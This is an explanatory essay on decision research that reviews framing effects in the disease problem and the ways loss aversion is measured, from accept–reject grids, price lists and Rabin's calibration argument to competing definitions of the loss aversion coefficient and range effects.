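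Four domains, four multipliers, 13 probabilities and three ways of writing them make 624 combinations, without counting the other features. No ordinary experiment could test each combination with enough people to give a reliable answer. A metastudy doesn't have to, because it combines every feature with many values of the others. To test whether the domain matters, researchers can compare all the problems about lives with all the problems about money. Random assignment makes the amounts, probabilities and layouts similar in both groups, so a difference in the framing effect is likely to come from the domain.

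DeKay's later experiment in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete* omitted this step. The disease scenario always offered a two-fifths chance of the better outcome, and the wildfire scenario always offered one-fourth. This didn't affect the main test, which compared frames within the same scenarios. But if the framing effect had been larger for disease than for wildfire, nobody could have told whether the topic or the probability was responsible.

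The framing effect averaged about 26 percentage points and persisted through nearly all of these changes. That persistence is stronger evidence of generality than a pooled average of similar size, because it shows that the effect does not depend on the particular numbers and story Tversky and Kahneman chose.

*Probabilities and the Risky-Choice Framing Effect*, a follow-up to the metastudy, found that the framing effect was smaller for extreme probabilities, such as 1% and 99%, than for moderate ones. The usual one-third chance is moderate, so experiments that copy it will tend to find larger effects than experiments with very low or very high probabilities. Cumulative prospect theory, the 1992 version, predicts that the usual pattern will reverse when the probability is low. People should then gamble for gains and avoid gambles for losses, because they give too much weight to small probabilities.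 The 1999 meta-analysis found no such reversal.

A metastudy's designers can randomize only what they think to include and are able to change. They can assign someone to read about crops, but not to live in another country or to answer during a pandemic.

### A failed replication during the pandemic

Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, reports an exception to the usual result. In September and October 2020, 1,000 Americans answered a version of the disease problem in a national election survey. They imagined being in charge of their state's pandemic policy and read that ending all restrictions would cause 600 deaths per week. They chose between two ways to loosen the rules. One option was described as saving "200 of those 600 people" in the gain frame and as resulting in 400 deaths in the loss frame. The other option was the usual gamble.

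The share who chose the sure option was about 5 percentage points higher in the gain frame than in the loss frame, a difference that was not statistically significant. With about 330 people per version, the margin of error is roughly 8 points in either direction, so the result is compatible with no effect but not with the 26-point effect from the metastudy.

The survey gives little support to one possible explanation, that the pandemic made the problem real and people ignore wording when they take a decision seriously. Among people who knew somebody who had died of COVID, 66% chose the sure option in the gain frame and 46% in the loss frame. Among people who did not, the figures were 54% and 48%. If seriousness removed the effect, the first gap should have been smaller than the second. However, only 134 people knew somebody who had died, and their 20-point gap could be due to chance.

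Gaines also changed the wording of the gain frame, repeating the total in the phrase "200 of those 600 people." This makes it easier to see that the options have the same expected value, and it reminds readers of the other 400. But the answers differed most from the 1981 results in the loss frame, where the sure option's description still mentioned only the deaths.

A third version described both the deaths and the lives saved, like Druckman's control condition. If describing both removes the frame, the share of people choosing the sure option should fall between the shares for the other two versions. In Gaines's survey, more people chose the sure option in this version than in either of the others. Describing both sides may therefore affect choices itself, so it can't be assumed to be a neutral baseline.

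Other researchers repeated the disease problem in 2020 and got different results. Gaines compared the survey with 11 estimates from six other articles. Most were at least as large as the Many Labs estimate, but none reached the original 50 points. The effect differed little whether the question mentioned COVID or an unnamed disease, so the pandemic setting alone probably doesn't explain why Gaines found such a small effect.

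## Testing loss aversion with gambles that mix gains and losses

Researchers can estimate λ from mixed gambles, whereas it cancels out of the disease problem. Suppose someone is indifferent between refusing and accepting a bet with an even chance of winning $20 or losing $10. The possible gain then exactly offsets the possible loss, so a dollar lost seems to weigh as much as two dollars won, and λ is 2. In *What Is Loss Aversion?*, Poldrack imagines a friend offering to toss a coin for $20 and writes that most people would want to be able to win at least twice what they could lose.

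The calculation assumes, among other things, that value is proportional to the amount won or lost. If value instead follows a power function with an exponent of 0.88, winning $20 is worth only 1.84 times as much as winning $10, so λ would be 1.84. The calculation also assumes that an even chance has the same weight for a gain as for a loss. With the decision weights that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, it has a weight of 0.42 for a gain and 0.45 for a loss, which lowers λ further, to about 1.70.

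The simple calculation also assumes that people measure gains and losses from what they would have if they refused the bet. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu (2017) found that the most common reference points were the status quo and a security level, which is the most a person can guarantee themselves. Both are zero for a bet that one can refuse, so the assumption looks safe for most people. But a fifth of the participants used a reference point based on expectations, and the calculation can fail for them.

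Finally, the person must have no other reason to refuse. Most of the argument about mixed gambles concerns this assumption.

### A grid of 256 gambles

In an accept–reject task, a person accepts or rejects a series of mixed gambles. Tom and colleagues (2007), in *The Neural Basis of Loss Aversion in Decision-Making Under Risk*, gave this task to 16 people while scanning their brains. Each gamble offered a 50% chance of winning one amount and a 50% chance of losing another. Gains ranged from $10 to $40 in $2 steps, and losses from $5 to $20 in $1 steps. Pairing every gain with every loss produced 256 gambles (16 × 16). Participants answered "strongly accept", "weakly accept", "weakly reject" or "strongly reject". The experimenters hoped that offering four answers would make people think about each gamble instead of applying a fixed rule.

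They then estimated, for each person, how much an extra dollar of gain raised the chance of accepting and how much an extra dollar of loss lowered it. Dividing the effect of losses by the effect of gains gives λ. The median was 1.93, and individuals ranged from 0.99 to 6.75. People also took longest to decide when the gain was about twice the loss, as expected if those gambles were hardest to judge.

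A grid of gambles varies the gain and the loss separately, which helps distinguish people who would answer a single question the same way. Suppose Anna and Ben are both indifferent between accepting and refusing a 50-50 gamble to win $20 or lose $10. Anna weighs losses twice as heavily as gains. Ben weighs them equally but dislikes betting, so he accepts only if the gain exceeds the loss by at least $10. If the possible loss is $20, Anna needs a gain of $40 and Ben needs $30, so only Ben accepts a gamble that offers $36. If the possible loss is $5, Anna needs $10 and Ben needs $15, so only Anna accepts a gamble that offers $12.

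But the range of amounts can affect the estimate. Tom and colleagues made the gains twice as large as the losses because earlier studies had led them to expect a λ of about 2. This spread people's answers from strong acceptance to strong rejection, but it also put the expected λ in the middle of the grid.

In the scans, activity in the striatum, a region involved in reward, rose with the possible gain and fell with the possible loss. The fall was steeper than the rise in 14 of the 16 people, and the difference was larger in people with a higher λ. This is good evidence that refusals reflect how people valued the gambles while deciding, but weaker evidence about why losses counted for more, because the losses covered half as wide a range as the gains. A response that adapts to the range on offer could also be steeper for losses.

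### Price lists

A price list is a shorter test in which the gain stays the same from row to row while the loss grows, and the person marks each row "accept" or "reject". In *Moderating Loss Aversion*, Mrkva, Johnson and colleagues (2020) offered 360 German-speaking car buyers six coin tosses that could win €6 or lose €2, €3, €4, €5, €6 or €7. They estimated each person's loss aversion, λ, by dividing €6 by the smallest loss that the person refused. Someone who would risk €2 but not €3 got a λ of 2. Those choices fit any λ between 2 and 3, and this method always gives the lowest value in the range.

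Shapiro and Vu (2025), in *Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers*, used two longer lists with students in Vietnam who had just finished a market experiment. In the first list, students could win 10,000 dong (about 43 US cents), and the possible loss rose from nothing to 10,000 dong over 11 rows. The second list had 21 rows, with a gain of 20,000 dong and losses of up to 20,000 dong. A student who started refusing at a loss of 5,000 dong in the first list and 8,000 dong in the second would have gain-to-loss ratios of 10/5 = 2 and 20/8 = 2.5, which average to a λ of 2.25.

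At the end, a coin toss picked one of the lists and a random draw picked one of its rows. If the student had accepted that gamble, another coin toss decided the outcome, and the experimenters added the gain to the student's pay or subtracted the loss. Playing only one row gives students a reason to treat each gamble as if it were the only one. If they had to play every gamble they accepted, wins and losses would partly cancel out, and accepting many would be less risky than accepting one.

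The method works only for people who switch once. If a student accepts a loss of 4,000, refuses 5,000 and accepts 6,000, no single λ fits the answers. More than one switch occurred among 27.5% of students in the short list and 28.8% in the long list. Only 44 students had a single sensible switching point in both lists, and their median λ was 2.58. Including students who had one in only one of the lists raises the number to 56 and lowers the median to 2.25. The students who remain may be more attentive or better at arithmetic than the others, so their median may not describe the whole group.

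Mrkva and colleagues excluded only 3.2% of people for inconsistent answers in four surveys of American households. Their lists had four or six rows, which gave people fewer chances to contradict themselves but also measured λ more coarsely.

### Choosing between two gambles

Researchers can also have people choose between two mixed gambles, with no option to refuse both. For example, one gamble might offer an even chance of winning or losing $5, and the other an even chance of winning or losing $15. If value is linear in money, someone with a λ of 1 values both gambles at zero and has no reason to prefer either. Someone with a λ of 2 values them at −2.5 and −7.5, and so chooses the smaller bet. The experimenter can then improve the larger bet until the person switches.

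Both options are bets, so a reluctance to bet can't explain the result. Mrkva and colleagues cite a series of studies that used such choices, including ones by Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and L'Haridon and by Brooks and Zank, and report that people were loss averse across them. But the smaller bet is also less risky, so a person could choose it out of ordinary risk aversion, and rewording the options can't rule that out.

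### Could ordinary risk aversion explain the refusals?

In 2000, Rabin proved that a curved utility function cannot sensibly explain why people refuse small bets. Economists call this the calibration argument. A simple example starts with a person who, at any level of wealth, would refuse an even chance of losing $10 or winning $11.

Call the utility of the last $10 this person owns r. Refusing the bet means that another $11 would add at most r. If they were $11 richer they would refuse again, so a further $11 would add no more than the last $10 they then owned. Those $10 are the less valuable part of the $11 they have just gained, so they carry at most 10/11 of its utility. The same step applies to every further $11. The most that any prize could add, however large, is therefore

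r × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 11r.

Losses get worse at a similar rate. The first $20 lost costs at least 2r. A person who is $20 poorer still refuses the bet, which implies that each $10 of the next $20 costs at least 1.1r. For the $20 after that the figure is at least 1.21r, and so on. Losing $100 costs at least

2r × (1 + 1.1 + 1.21 + 1.331 + 1.4641) = 12.2r.

Since 12.2r is more than 11r, this person would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning any sum, however large. Hardly anybody would do that, so something else, such as a kink at the reference point, must explain why people refuse the small bet.

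Some economists object that expected utility need not apply to total wealth. If people apply a utility curve to each gain or loss as it comes, refusing a gamble today implies little about what they would do at another level of wealth. The objection is logically sound, but a curve that measures gains and losses from a person's current position already contains a reference point, which is much of what prospect theory added.

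Rabin's argument doesn't establish loss aversion either. Someone who gives the better outcome of an even bet a weight of less than 10/21, or about 0.48, would refuse to risk $10 for $11 even with no kink in their utility. An experimenter can test this by adding $10 to every outcome, so that the choice is between a sure $10 and an even chance of $21 or nothing. Curved utility and low weights on the better outcome should also discourage people from taking this gamble. If a person takes it but won't risk $10 to win $11, the prospect of a loss is the more likely reason for the refusal.

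Another check is to offer small bets to rich people. A loss of $20 is trivial to a millionaire, so on the ordinary account a millionaire should accept almost any favorable bet of that size. Mrkva and colleagues' sample of American households included more than 3,000 millionaires. Only 21% of them would take an even chance of winning $20 or losing $15, and only 22% would risk $50 to win $100. Their median λ was 2, the same as for the whole sample. Wealth doesn't explain these refusals, although other features of the question might.

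### Inaction and the habit of refusing

The marketing scholar David Gal has argued that much apparent loss aversion is really inertia. An accept–reject task can't separate the two, because refusing the bet both avoids a possible loss and leaves things as they are. A better design makes the gamble the status quo, so that people have to act to get rid of it. Inertia would then lead them to keep the gamble, while loss aversion would lead them to give it up. Undark's *Among Social Scientists, a Vigorous Debate Over Loss Aversion* (2021) describes six experiments in which Eyal Ert and Ido Erev varied features of the task, including the stakes and which option preserved the status quo. In their words, losses loomed larger than gains "in some settings, but not in others".

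A simpler remedy is to change the wording. Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, randomly assigned 401 online workers to one of two versions of the same imaginary $6 gambles. In one version, people answered "accept" or "reject". In the other, they chose between the gamble and "get 0", so that both answers were a choice of something. The average λ was 1.00 with "accept" and "reject" and 0.84 with "get 0". The wording therefore changed λ by 0.16, which is far too little to raise it from 1 to 2.

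Mrkva and colleagues answer the inertia argument partly with their survey data. People with a higher λ held more of their wealth in bonds, which they normally have to take action to buy. But the association was tiny (d = 0.04), so it is weak evidence against the inertia argument.

Some people may also refuse out of habit, because they disapprove of gambling or suspect a trick. Gambles that nobody has a good reason to turn down can reveal this. Shapiro and Vu's lists began with a row in which students could win but not lose, and a student who refused it was not weighing gains against losses. Among Zeif and Yechiam's online workers, the share who accepted fell from about 94% when the loss was small to 6% when it was large, so few can have been refusing everything. This check would not detect a milder reluctance, like Ben's. To separate that from loss aversion, the experimenter has to vary gains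 and losses independently, as in the grid, or have people choose between two gambles.

### Lists that lean one way

The layout of a price list can raise λ even if people have no particular attitude to losses. In three of the American surveys, the possible gain was $100 and the possible losses were $10, $25, $50 and $100, so no loss was larger than the gain. Someone who picked a switching row at random would get a λ of 10, 4, 2 or 1, or 0 if they accepted every gamble, which averages 3.4. Zeif and Yechiam, who count one of the rows slightly differently, get 3.47.

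The average λ in those surveys was between 3.3 and 3.7, and the median was 2, which is also the median for random switching. Only about 4% of respondents accepted an even chance of winning or losing $100, whereas guessers would accept it about 20% of the time, so the matching medians don't mean that people were guessing. Still, the average λ from such a list is poor evidence of loss aversion by itself, since careless people and loss-averse people can produce the same figure.

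Shapiro and Vu's lists have the same bias. They stop where the loss equals the gain, so the lowest possible score is 1, even for a student who weighs gains more heavily than losses.

The order of the rows may matter too. When losses rise steadily, people can see the list as a single multiple-choice question and look for the best row instead of judging each gamble. Zeif and Yechiam tested this by giving 400 people the original lists. Half saw the rows in rising order and half saw them in random order. Random order lowered the average λ from 1.59 to 1.32 for the $6 gambles but made no detectable difference for the $100 gambles.

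Researchers can fix both problems by spacing the losses evenly above and below the gain, showing each gamble on its own screen and shuffling the order. A $6 gain then comes with losses of $4, $5, $6, $7 and $8.

### The dispute over small stakes

Critics have long doubted that λ is a fixed number that applies equally to a $6 bet and a $100 bet. Yechiam (2018), in *Acceptable losses*, reviewed the early studies that Kahneman and Tversky relied on and argued that proponents of loss aversion had read too much into them, because the studies showed extra weight on very large losses but often not on smaller ones.

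Mrkva and colleagues studied 17,720 people and concluded that loss aversion holds for small sums as well. In the survey with $20 gains, 14% of people would risk losing $15 and about 5% would risk losing $20. The European car buyers were far less cautious. Only 52% of them refused to risk €5 to win €6, and their average λ was 1.12 (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 1.17).

Even that figure may overstate loss aversion. As Zeif and Yechiam point out, if one person gives losses double weight and another gives gains double weight, their λs are 2 and 0.5, which average to 1.25 even though the two attitudes balance. But Mrkva and colleagues always took the lowest λ that fitted a person's choices, which lowers the average. An average of 1.12 is too close to 1 to show whether people are loss averse on average.

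Zeif and Yechiam first reproduced the result with the original amounts. They then ran five studies, with a total of 2,001 people, in which the losses were spread evenly above and below the gain and appeared in random order. The table shows the share of people who accepted an even chance of winning or losing the same sum. It omits one study that used real money.

| Sum to win or lose | Original lists, American households | Original lists, online workers | Symmetric lists, online workers |
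|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | – | 23% | 51% and 52% |
| $10 | – | – | 64% |
| $20 | about 5% | – | 50% |
| $40 | – | – | 35% |
| $100 | about 4% | 7% | 27% and 34% |

With the symmetric lists, people were evenly divided over bets of $6 and $20, and most wanted to take the $10 bet. They began to show reluctance at $40, where the average λ was 1.16, and were clearly reluctant at $100. Describing the $100 gambles as investments instead of lotteries made no difference. FORRT's *Moderating Loss Aversion*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists the outcome as "mixed". That seems right, because the original finding replicated with the original list but disappeared for small sums with the symmetric lists.

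Symmetric lists are also biased. They make careless people look close to loss neutral, whereas the original lists make them look loss averse. Someone who picked a switching row at random in the $6 list would have an average λ of about 0.9, and the average in the first of these studies was 0.92.

Much of people's caution about small bets seems to come from the other bets shown alongside them. The best evidence is from people who saw the equal bet first, and so had nothing to compare it with. Zeif and Yechiam found that these people tended to be more willing to accept it. Even in the study with the original amounts, 53% of those who saw the $6 bet first took it, compared with 23% of the whole sample. The 53% is a rough figure, because with six lotteries in random order, only about 33 people can have seen that bet first. But the difference was in the same direction in the other studies.

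The effect of the stakes is harder to attribute to the layout. The same 400 people were offered the bets of $10, $20 and $40, and acceptance fell from 64% to 35% as the stakes rose. A fixed λ would produce this fall only if the value function bent less for losses than for gains. Zeif and Yechiam note that expected utility could explain why people become more cautious as the stakes rise, but Rabin's argument applies to the larger bets too. In Zeif and Yechiam's study of $100 gains, acceptance was closest to 50% when the loss was $70, and no plausible utility curve over total wealth bends that much for so little money. Neither a constant λ nor ordinary risk aversion explains the whole pattern.

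Experienced online workers may also be unusual, because they take many surveys and may not be bothered much by an imaginary $6 loss. But many of them refused the equal bets in the original lists, so their experience alone can't explain the difference between the layouts.

### Losing real money

Most of these losses were imaginary. Asking people to imagine a loss costs little, but they may misjudge how they would act if the money were theirs. Taking volunteers' own money raises ethical problems, so experimenters who want real losses usually give them money first. This makes λ harder to measure, because people may not regard the money as their own by the time they have to risk it.

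Zeif and Yechiam put $8 into a temporary account for each of 400 workers and offered them the symmetric $6 gambles. The researchers then picked one gamble at random and played it for real if the worker had accepted it. A worker who has come to think of the $8 as theirs sees an even chance of winning or losing $6, and should refuse it if their λ is above 1. But a worker who still counts from zero sees a choice between a sure $8 and an even chance of $14 or $2. Neither option involves a loss, so λ has no effect. With an exponent of 0.88, the sure $8 has a value of 6.2 and the gamble 6.0, so this worker is nearly indifferent.

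The equal bet was accepted by 68.5% of participants. The average λ was 0.64 and the median 0.86. The median is the better guide because the scoring rule assigns a λ of 0, meaning that losses carry no weight, to anyone who accepts every row. In the earlier study, workers who saw the same gambles and wording without real payment had an average of 0.84 and the same median of 0.86. Real payment therefore did not increase measured loss aversion.

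This comparison of payment schemes is imperfect because Zeif and Yechiam didn't assign people at random to real or imaginary money; the two groups came from separate studies. Those who played for real money had also just received an $8 gift, while those who imagined the gambles had not. If the gift made people bolder and the real stakes made them more careful, the two effects could have offset each other.

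Experimenters have tried to make the money feel more like the participant's own. Tom and colleagues paid people $30 one week before the scan, which gave them time to get used to having it or to spend it. Shapiro and Vu's students could lose money they had earned in more than an hour of work, and the largest possible loss, about 86 cents, was a typical hour's wage for a student. Both experiments found a median λ of about 2 or more, but in both, the gains were mostly or always at least as large as the losses. To find out how much the source of the money matters, an experimenter would have to give everyone the same symmetric gambles and randomly assign each person to imagine the stakes, receive the money on the spot, receive it a week earlier or earn it.

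## From choices to a loss aversion coefficient

To get a value of λ from someone's choices, a researcher needs a model of how people combine amounts and probabilities. Different models turn the same choice into different coefficients. Take a gamble with an even chance of winning G or losing L, and suppose a person doesn't mind whether they play it. In prospect theory, the two sides then balance:

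w⁺ × G^α = w⁻ × λ × L^β,

where w⁺ and w⁻ are the decision weights the person gives to an even chance of a gain and of a loss. Rearranging gives

λ = (w⁺/w⁻) × G^α / L^β.

For someone who is indifferent between accepting and rejecting an even chance of winning $20 or losing $10, this formula gives the earlier values of 2, 1.84 or 1.70, depending on the exponents and weights.

Unequal weights can also hide loss aversion. Bleichrodt and L’Haridon (2023), in *Prospect theory’s loss aversion is robust to stake size*, describe a person with linear value who is indifferent to an even chance of winning or losing the same sum. This person appears loss neutral, but if w⁺ is 0.5 and w⁻ is 0.4, λ is 1.25. They note that the two weights are close on average but vary a lot between people. Assuming equal weights should therefore distort an individual's λ more than a group's median.

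The choice of model can greatly change the estimate of λ. *Looming Large or Seeming Small?* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier survey of the general population in which the median λ ranged from 0.12 to 4.47, depending on the formulas its researchers assumed. Losses count about an eighth as much as gains at the lowest estimate and more than four times as much at the highest.

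### Dollars or cents

Many researchers give gains and losses the same exponent. Chapman and colleagues do this in their main estimates, so that λ captures every difference between gains and losses. If the exponents differ, λ alone no longer describes a person's attitude to losses.

Suppose α is 0.7, β is 0.9, λ is 1 and the weights are equal. A gain of $1 balances a loss of $1. But a loss of $100 has a value of −100^0.9 = −63.1, and only a gain of about $373 balances it. A gain of about 5 cents balances a loss of 10 cents. So even though λ is 1, this person is strongly loss averse about large sums, and gives gains more weight than equal losses when the sums are under $1.

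λ compares a loss and a gain of one unit of money, and the unit is arbitrary. To fit the same choices, λ has to be 0.40 if the researcher records them in cents and 2.51 if in hundreds of dollars. In general, switching to a unit k times smaller multiplies λ by k^(α−β), so λ stays the same only if the exponents are equal. Two experiments in different currencies could therefore report different coefficients for people who behave identically.

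Setting α equal to β removes the problem by assumption, but the assumption holds better for groups than for individuals. *Loss Aversion Under Prospect Theory* (Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and Paraschiv, 2007) measured both curves for 48 economics students in France. The median exponents were almost the same, 0.72 for gains and 0.73 for losses, but the correlation between students' two exponents was only 0.39. Applying each student's gain exponent to their losses barely changed the median λ, but it misclassified about a third of the students under each of three common definitions of loss aversion.

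### Competing definitions

Researchers also disagree about what λ should measure. Brown, Vieider and colleagues, in *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, list six definitions. Some compare the values of gains and losses, and others compare the slopes of the value function, meaning how much one more franc adds or takes away. Abdellaoui and colleagues applied five of the six to the same students' answers:

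| What λ compares | Formula | Median λ | Loss-averse students, of 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A loss with an equal gain, over many amounts | −v(−x) / v(x) | 1.69 | 39 |
| A loss of one unit with a gain of one unit | −v(−1) / v(1) | – | – |
| The slope at a loss with the slope at an equal gain, over many amounts | v′(−x) / v′(x) | 1.48 | 30 |
| The lowest value per franc among losses with the highest among gains | min v(−x)/(−x) ÷ max v(y)/y | 0.74 | 15 |
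| The gentlest slope among losses with the steepest among gains | min v′(−x) ÷ max v′(y) | 0.43 | 13 |
| The slope just below zero with the slope just above it | v′(0⁻) / v′(0⁺) | 2.54 | 35 |

The definitions with medians below 1 require every loss, however large, to weigh more per franc than any gain, however small. Diminishing sensitivity makes large losses weigh little per franc, so most people fail this test even if they mind each loss more than an equal gain. One student's coefficient was 0.12 by the gentlest-slope definition, 2.53 when equal gains and losses were compared, and 56 by the slopes at zero.

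*An Index of Loss Aversion* (Köbberling and Wakker, 2005) defines loss aversion as the ratio of the value function's slope just below zero to its slope just above zero. This ratio measures only the kink at the reference point, so it separates loss aversion from the curvature of the value function and from probability weighting. It doesn't depend on the unit of payment, because switching from dollars to cents changes both slopes by the same factor.

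But this definition fits badly with the usual power formula. With exponents below 1, both slopes grow without limit as the amounts approach zero. Their ratio equals λ if α and β are equal, but if α is 0.7 and β is 0.9, it shrinks to zero whatever λ is. Researchers can avoid the formula by measuring small amounts directly, but then a small error in an answer has a large effect on the ratio. Among the French students, the mean ratio was 8.27, more than three times the median, and one student's ratio was 71.

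The definition of loss aversion affects what counts as evidence for it. Ert and Erev (2013), in *On the descriptive value of loss aversion in decisions under risk*, use a behavioral test, which is whether people turn down an even chance of winning or losing the same sum. As Bleichrodt and L'Haridon recount, 78% of participants turned down a gamble over 100 shekels (about $30), but only 52% turned down one over 10 shekels. Ert and Erev concluded that loss aversion disappears for small stakes. Bleichrodt and L'Haridon object that a person's kink could be the same in both cases, and that different curvature for gains and losses could produce the change.

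The two sides are partly answering different questions. An employer or bank predicting whether people will take a small risk needs to know what they do, while a theorist explaining why they do it needs to measure the kink separately. Schmidt and Zank (2005), in *What is Loss Aversion?*, start from behavior and conclude that, in the 1992 version of prospect theory, both the weights and the value function carry loss aversion, which would make λ only part of it.

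### Noise and a bias toward refusal

The equations so far assume that a person always accepts a gamble worth more than zero and always refuses one worth less. Real people sometimes give different answers to the same question, so researchers fit a rule for the probability of accepting. Walasek and Stewart (2014), in *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse*, used a common one, which assumes linear value and equal weights. With the loss L written as a positive number, it is

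ln[P / (1 − P)] = b₀ + b_G × G − b_L × L,

where P is the probability of accepting. The coefficient λ is b_L/b_G. The sizes of b_G and b_L show how consistently the person chooses, and b₀ is a bias toward accepting or refusing that doesn't depend on the amounts.

With b₀ = 0, b_G = 0.2 and b_L = 0.4, λ is 2, and the person has a 50% chance of accepting a gamble to win $20 or lose $10. Raising the gain to $24 increases that chance to 69%. A person with noisier choices, with b_G = 0.1 and b_L = 0.2, would have only a 60% chance of accepting the $24 gamble, but their λ is also 2.

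Leaving out the bias term b₀ can make a dislike of betting look like loss aversion. Ben, from the discussion of accept–reject tasks, weighs gains and losses equally, so his λ is 1, but he bets only if the gain exceeds the loss by at least $10. His break-even gains for losses of $5, $10, $15 and $20 are therefore $15, $20, $25 and $30, which are 3, 2, 1.67 and 1.5 times the loss. A model without b₀ fits a single multiple to all four. The best-fitting straight line through zero has a slope of 1.67, so his estimated λ is 1.67. A bias toward accepting would lower the estimate in the same way.

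Including b₀ helps only if the gambles vary enough. For losses between $12 and $18, Ben's rule requires gains between $22 and $28, while a person with a λ of 1.67 and no bias requires gains between $20 and $30. The two rules never differ by more than $2 in that range, so a few noisy answers can't distinguish them. In *Acceptance of mixed gambles is sensitive to the range of gains and losses experienced*, Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2021) report that when they simulated people with known biases and λs, the estimates of the two were highly correlated and both poor. They think accept–reject choices cannot give a reliable λ for an individual.

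Response times can help distinguish loss aversion from a general tendency to refuse gambles. A drift-diffusion model treats a decision as a running total of noisy evidence, which starts between an "accept" boundary and a "reject" boundary and moves until it reaches one of them. The average speed and direction of this movement, called the drift, depend on the value of the gamble. A person inclined to refuse before seeing the amounts starts closer to the reject boundary. A loss-averse person may start in the middle, but a possible loss shifts the drift toward refusal.

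Suppose the boundaries are 2 units apart, the noise has a variance of 1 per second, and the drift is 0.05 × (G − λL). Someone with a λ of 1 has no drift when offered a gamble to win or lose $10. If they start 40% of the way from "reject" to "accept", they accept the gamble 40% of the time. A researcher who wrongly assumes the person starts in the middle needs a drift of about −0.20 to explain the 40% acceptance rate, which implies a λ of 1.41.

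Response times would show the mistake. The person with the biased start deliberates for about a quarter less time on average when refusing the gamble than when accepting it. If the refusals instead came from a λ of 1.41 and a start in the middle, acceptances and refusals would take equally long. A model fitted to both choices and response times can use this difference, although real response times also include reading and pressing a button.

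### Methods that assume less

A researcher can arrange the questions so that the unknown curves and weights cancel out, which avoids the need to fit a formula to scattered choices. Abdellaoui and colleagues did this with a chain of indifferences, in which each answer determines the amounts in the next question.

They first found the probability that each student treated as one half. In their illustration for losses, one option is a 33% chance of losing 1,000 francs and otherwise losing 600. The other is a 33% chance of a larger loss and otherwise losing 100. The student is indifferent between them when the larger loss is 2,200 francs. Repeating the question with 2,200 in place of 1,000 gives a third, even larger loss. Each increase offsets the same improvement, from losing 600 to losing 100, so 2,200 francs lies halfway in value between the other two losses. If a student is indifferent between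 losing that amount for certain and a gamble on the other two losses, the probability of the largest loss must have a decision weight of one half. The median probability was 59% for losses and 60% for gains.

With that probability, the researchers could find the loss halfway in value between any two others by asking a single question. They used this method to trace each student's value function for losses of up to 100,000 francs, about a year's income for the students.

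The next step connected losses to gains, starting from a loss A on the curve. The student first named a loss B such that an even chance of losing B, and otherwise nothing, was as bad as losing A for sure. The student then named a gain C that made an even chance of winning C or losing B just acceptable, and finally a sure gain D worth as much as an even chance of winning C. The value of D must be equal and opposite to the value of A, because the decision weights cancel out. The researchers could then trace the curve for gains as they had for losses.

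At every size compared, the median gain was nearly twice the median loss of equal and opposite subjective value. The best-fitting ratio was 1.93. The computer narrowed down each amount through five or seven choices, so students didn't have to name any amounts themselves.

This method requires a long interview, and an early mistake affects every later answer. Abdellaoui and colleagues cite studies of similar chains of questions in which such errors made little difference. But one of their own checks failed, because four questions that should all have produced the same probability gave medians between 52% and 64%. The losses were also imaginary, because they were too large to impose on participants.

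Bleichrodt and L’Haridon used a shorter chain from 2016. For small stakes, the first step is to find the loss, say €8, that makes an even chance of gaining €10 or losing that amount just acceptable. The student then gives a sure gain worth as much as an even chance of gaining €10, say €4, and a sure loss as bad as an even chance of losing €8, say €3. Gaining €4 is then as good as losing €3 is bad, so λ is 4/3, or 1.33.

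They measured 242 students in Rotterdam this way, after removing 23 who had chosen plainly worse options in important early questions. When the students knew the probabilities, the median λ was 1.24 with a starting gain of €10 and 1.35 with €2,000. When they didn't, the medians were 1.33 and 1.44. All four medians were reliably above 1, and they did not differ significantly with the stakes. The estimates are meant to reflect the slopes at zero, but the method uses average slopes between zero and the sure amounts. This approximation is reasonable for a few euros and rougher for hundreds.

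Such chains are usually too long for surveys. A quicker method is to estimate curvature from gambles without losses, hold it fixed, and then estimate λ from mixed gambles. Suppose someone values an even chance of $10 at $4. If their decision weights equal the probabilities, then ½ × 10^α = 4^α, so α is 0.76. If they are also indifferent to accepting a gamble with even chances of winning $10 and losing $5, and losses have the same curvature, λ is 2^0.76 = 1.69. But linear value and a decision weight of 0.4 would also explain the $4. If an even chance of a loss has that weight too, λ is 2. Estimating curvature first avoids confusing it with λ, but the result still depends on an assumption about weights.

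Economists Dean and Ortoleva designed questions that measure risk aversion and loss aversion separately. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) put these questions to 2,058 Americans, using three to estimate a risk aversion coefficient and four to estimate a loss aversion coefficient. Chapman and colleagues instead estimate both at once. Their program updates its estimates after every answer and picks the most informative next question, which also lets it allow for inconsistent answers.

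### Can the range of amounts create λ?

In the brain-scanning experiment by Tom and colleagues, gains went up to $40, losses went up to $20, and the median λ was 1.93. Walasek and Stewart argued that the ranges had produced this median. They relied on decision by sampling, a theory in which people judge an amount by its rank among others they remember. For someone who has seen $5, $10, $20, $25 and $50, an amount of $12 is larger than two of the five, so its value is 2/5.

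If gains are evenly spaced up to $40, a gain of $20 ranks halfway. If losses are evenly spaced up to $20, a loss of $10 also ranks halfway. The $20 gain and the $10 loss therefore balance, and the researcher records a λ of 2 even though the person applies the same rule to gains and losses. Swapping the ranges should give a λ of 0.5, and equal ranges should give 1.

Walasek and Stewart tested this in four experiments by randomly assigning people to different ranges. Their model included a bias term. The table gives the median λ:

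| Experiment | Wide gains, narrow losses | Equal ranges | Narrow gains, wide losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 358 online workers, up to $20 or $40 | 1.79 | 1.00 and 1.02 | 0.88 |
| 423 online workers, same amounts | 1.59 | 1.01 and 1.02 | 0.81 |
| 429 online workers, up to $20 or $60 | 2.28 | – | 1.01 |
| 88 people in a laboratory, up to $20 or $40 | 1.81 | 1.23 | 0.93 |

Laboratory participants could actually win or lose a tenth of the stated amounts. The pattern was consistent, but the reversals were much weaker than the theory's simple prediction of 0.5. With losses up to $60, there was no reversal. Walasek and Stewart suggest that facing so many bad gambles may have led people to refuse most of them or to decide in some other way.

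André and de Langhe (2021), in *No Evidence for Loss Aversion Disappearance and Reversal*, objected that each group's λ came from different gambles, so the groups were not measured in the same way and their results could not be compared. When they analyzed only the gambles that all groups had seen, the differences in λ disappeared.

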